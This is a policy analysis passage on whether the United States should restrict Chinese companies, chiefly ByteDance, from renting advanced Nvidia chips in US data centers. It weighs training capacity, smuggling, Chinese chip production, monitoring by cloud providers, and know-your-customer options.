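The market abroad has already changed. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. ByteDance may now need a license to keep renting its 2,000 B200 chips in Norway. If those chips are all in one data center, their total processing performance (TPP) is about 72 million, six times the rule's threshold.

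Rentals in Texas still need no license, so Chinese companies seem likely to shift some of their renting there. No public figures show such a shift yet, but the rule is only a few weeks old, and a contract for thousands of chips can take months to negotiate.

Chinese companies also have good reasons not to rent in the United States. Tan thinks they have probably preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. Many have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, and may apply for licenses to keep it. A company that signs a three-year rental in Texas now also risks Congress restricting it before the contract ends. That risk matters less for a two-month training run, so if demand does move to the United States, short rentals for training may move first.

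### Whether rented chips can train leading models

People who want to restrict US rentals need to show that rented chips are good enough to train leading models, that US supply adds something important, and that Chinese companies could not easily replace it. The evidence for the first claim is strong.

The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, would take if each chip matched a GB200 and ran at 40% of its peak speed.

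| Blackwell chips | Example | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | INF Tech's reported rental in Indonesia | About 17 months |
| 10,000 | Low estimate for ByteDance in the United States | About 4 months |
| 60,000 | Central estimate | About 19 days |
| 200,000 | High estimate | About 6 days |

Even the low estimate would be enough to train a very large model if ByteDance could use all the chips for one job, but whether it could is the main doubt. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so 10,000 in one building are much more useful than 1,000 in each of ten cities. The center's figure is a total across providers, and some of the chips may be serving users.

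Chinese companies have already trained models on rented hardware in other countries. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also finds that China's top developers still depend mostly on Nvidia. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 made Washington pay more attention to remote access, and by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas.

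The argument is much weaker for small customers. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, reportedly used its chips to train systems for finance and science. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The table's estimate of 17 months suggests that training one is possible, but the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

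### How much US supply adds

In an essay for the Hudson Institute, David Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. He cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. If the low end of that range is right, ByteDance alone may be renting about as much computing in the United States as Huawei produces in a year.

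The rentals are also large compared with legal imports. Licenses for Nvidia's H200 reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 chips, but cloud rentals have no such cap, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026. In peak speed, 60,000 top Blackwell chips match about 150,000 H200s, which is twice the cap.

The US rentals look modest, however, compared with all the computing Chinese companies use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwell chips equal about 150,000 H100s, or 7.5% of the 2025 total, and that share will be smaller by the end of 2026 if the total has grown. Epoch's range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a spread several times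 larger than all the US rentals.

Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in April that Chinese labs, particularly startups, lack computing partly because they have limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. At $80,000 per chip, renting 10,000 chips would cost $800 million, so many startups could not afford a large cluster in Texas no matter how permissive the law was.

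A restriction would therefore mostly affect a few rich companies, ByteDance most of all. Losing the US rentals would be a noticeable but not crippling setback for China as a whole.

### Where the demand would go

If Congress barred Chinese companies from renting chips in the United States, ByteDance would look for the same computing elsewhere. A year ago it could have rented more chips in Malaysia, so restricting rentals in Texas alone would have achieved very little. The November rule makes renting abroad much harder. At the unlicensed limit of about 300 GB200 chips per site, ByteDance would need about 200 sites to replace 60,000 chips, and it couldn't use them together for one large training run.

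If the US restricted these rentals, smuggling would probably replace some of the lost computing. Pilz told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would likely have to shift toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia becomes more difficult. He also described US data centers as a predictable way to get access. Smuggling is unpredictable because customs officers may seize a shipment, so a company can't plan a six-month project around it as it could around a rental contract.

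Chinese chips could not fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about its factories. Later years are the more serious worry. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to build its own AI capabilities by making it feel its dependence more sharply.

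But Beijing was already pushing companies toward domestic chips. About ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy H200s earlier in 2026 but had received none, because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases to support local chipmakers, according to Reuters reporting in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Since Beijing discourages companies from buying even chips that Washington has approved for sale, leaving rentals open is unlikely to weaken its commitment to self-reliance much. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakening among the benefits of remote access, but describes China only as "(even slightly)" less motivated to use its own chips.

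Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, tries to quantify the tradeoff by comparing the computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, the Trump administration directs Chinese demand toward large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times larger the US total would be in 2030.

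| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Chinese demand to US clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls caused China's chip production to grow strongly instead of weakly, the US lead in computing power would be about fivefold, the same as if the government had left the route open and Chinese production had stayed weak. On these figures, strict controls would not shrink the US lead even if they spurred Chinese production, and they would widen it greatly if they didn't.

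Rhodium Group's comparison is a useful argument for strict controls in general, but a much weaker one for restricting rentals inside the United States. It changes several policies at once, so most of the difference could come from smuggling, the H200 licenses or rentals abroad. The figures also depend on forecasts of Chinese factory output that could easily be wrong.

### The case for leaving the route open

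Patel and colleagues argue that when Chinese labs use chips outside China, the profits go to American companies, and the US government can watch what the labs do and cut them off almost instantly. These advantages should be greatest when the chips are in the United States, where US courts have jurisdiction over the provider, the building and the electricity supply.

The revenue at stake is easy to exaggerate. A $4.8 billion contract matters to any cloud company, but if advanced chips are scarce, a provider that loses ByteDance can rent the same chips to another customer, perhaps at nearly the same price. The United States would lose much of that revenue only if the chips would otherwise sit idle or the provider would not have built the data center without the contract. American startups competing with ByteDance for the same servers could even benefit.

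Patel and colleagues also think American companies benefit from the research and open models that Chinese labs produce with these chips. Many US startups build on Chinese models because they can download and modify them. But supporters of controls see these models mainly as competition for US developers.

The ability to cut off access later is probably the most interesting reason to wait. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that the government "can pull only once", and using it now may give up future leverage for a small gain. If the government waits, it can threaten to cut off a Chinese company when the company badly needs the chips, and until then the company has less reason to prepare for losing them.

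This plan's weakness is timing, because a customer keeps any model it has already downloaded. A cluster of 60,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 19 days. An agency that learned about the run after a week would have 12 days left to find out what was happening, get a decision and order the provider to stop.

China could also retaliate against new controls. It responded to the Affiliates Rule and American tariffs with sweeping export restrictions on rare earths, which it has since suspended but could bring back. Tan notes that China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defense industry depends.

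Some common objections to cloud controls hardly apply to US rentals. Tan warns that Southeast Asian governments would resent American rules on data centers in their countries, and that operators there might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. A rule on data centers in the United States would not regulate anything in another country, and American operators are very unlikely to switch to Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

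### What a cloud provider can see

Both sides assume that someone can observe what a customer does. Supporters of open access want US authorities to watch Chinese labs, and most proposals to restrict access by purpose or size depend on providers recognizing a large training run.

A provider always knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it has to bill for them. Multiplying those two numbers by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the operations the customer performed. For 10,000 GB200 chips rented for 90 days, that limit is about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Real jobs run well below peak speed, but the estimate is enough to tell a possible frontier training run from a university project.

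Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can estimate how much computing a job has used, and whether it is large-scale training or inference, without reading customers' files. They can do this with information they largely already have. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference tends to rise and fall with user demand.

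These signs are less reliable when developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work looks like inference even though its purpose is training. A customer can also divide a project among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Tan adds that customers can use shell companies to hide who owns them and virtual private networks to disguise where their engineers are.

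The purpose of a training run is much harder to observe than its size. The same cluster, running at the same speed for the same number of weeks, could produce a shopping assistant or a model for planning cyberattacks. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the training data or test the model. Tan writes that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect customers' privacy, but have the technical ability to. That ability is limited because recent Nvidia chips can keep a customer's data encrypted in memory while processing it.

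US intelligence agencies may be able to see more. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. That would cover the Beijing parent's engineers when they log in to computers in Texas, but it applies less clearly to a Delaware subsidiary whose American staff run the same job from California. There is no public information on how much useful intelligence such rentals produce, and Chinese companies that expect surveillance may keep their most sensitive work on chips in China.

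US authorities could monitor domestic rentals fairly well, but they may not be doing so. BIS's 2024 proposal on customer identification has never taken effect. Until a similar rule does, the argument that open access lets the government monitor Chinese labs depends mostly on secret intelligence work and on what providers choose to notice.

### Options between a ban and open access

Egan and Heim proposed another approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The government would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. It could then control access more precisely than it controls chip sales, by limiting how much computing a customer uses or suspending access at any time.

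Tan's recommendations are similar. Providers would apply strict identity checks to known Entity List companies and their affiliates, and a customer that exceeded a certain amount of computing would trigger an audit. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. A small company that rents fifty chips to run a translation service would avoid this scrutiny, but ByteDance would have to explain how it uses its 60,000 chips.

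The threshold would need to apply to the total number of chips that related customers rent across all providers. Otherwise a parent company could set up ten subsidiaries and have each rent 6,000 chips from a different provider. No single provider could detect this, so a government office would have to combine their reports. Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, which is a reason to start with a high threshold that covers few customers.

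Reporting would be a sensible first step even for people who disagree about a ban, because the current evidence doesn't establish how many chips ByteDance rents or what it uses them for. If the government learned that ByteDance rented 10,000 chips and used them to serve American viewers, the case for restriction would be weak. It would be much stronger if ByteDance rented 200,000 and trained models on most of them.
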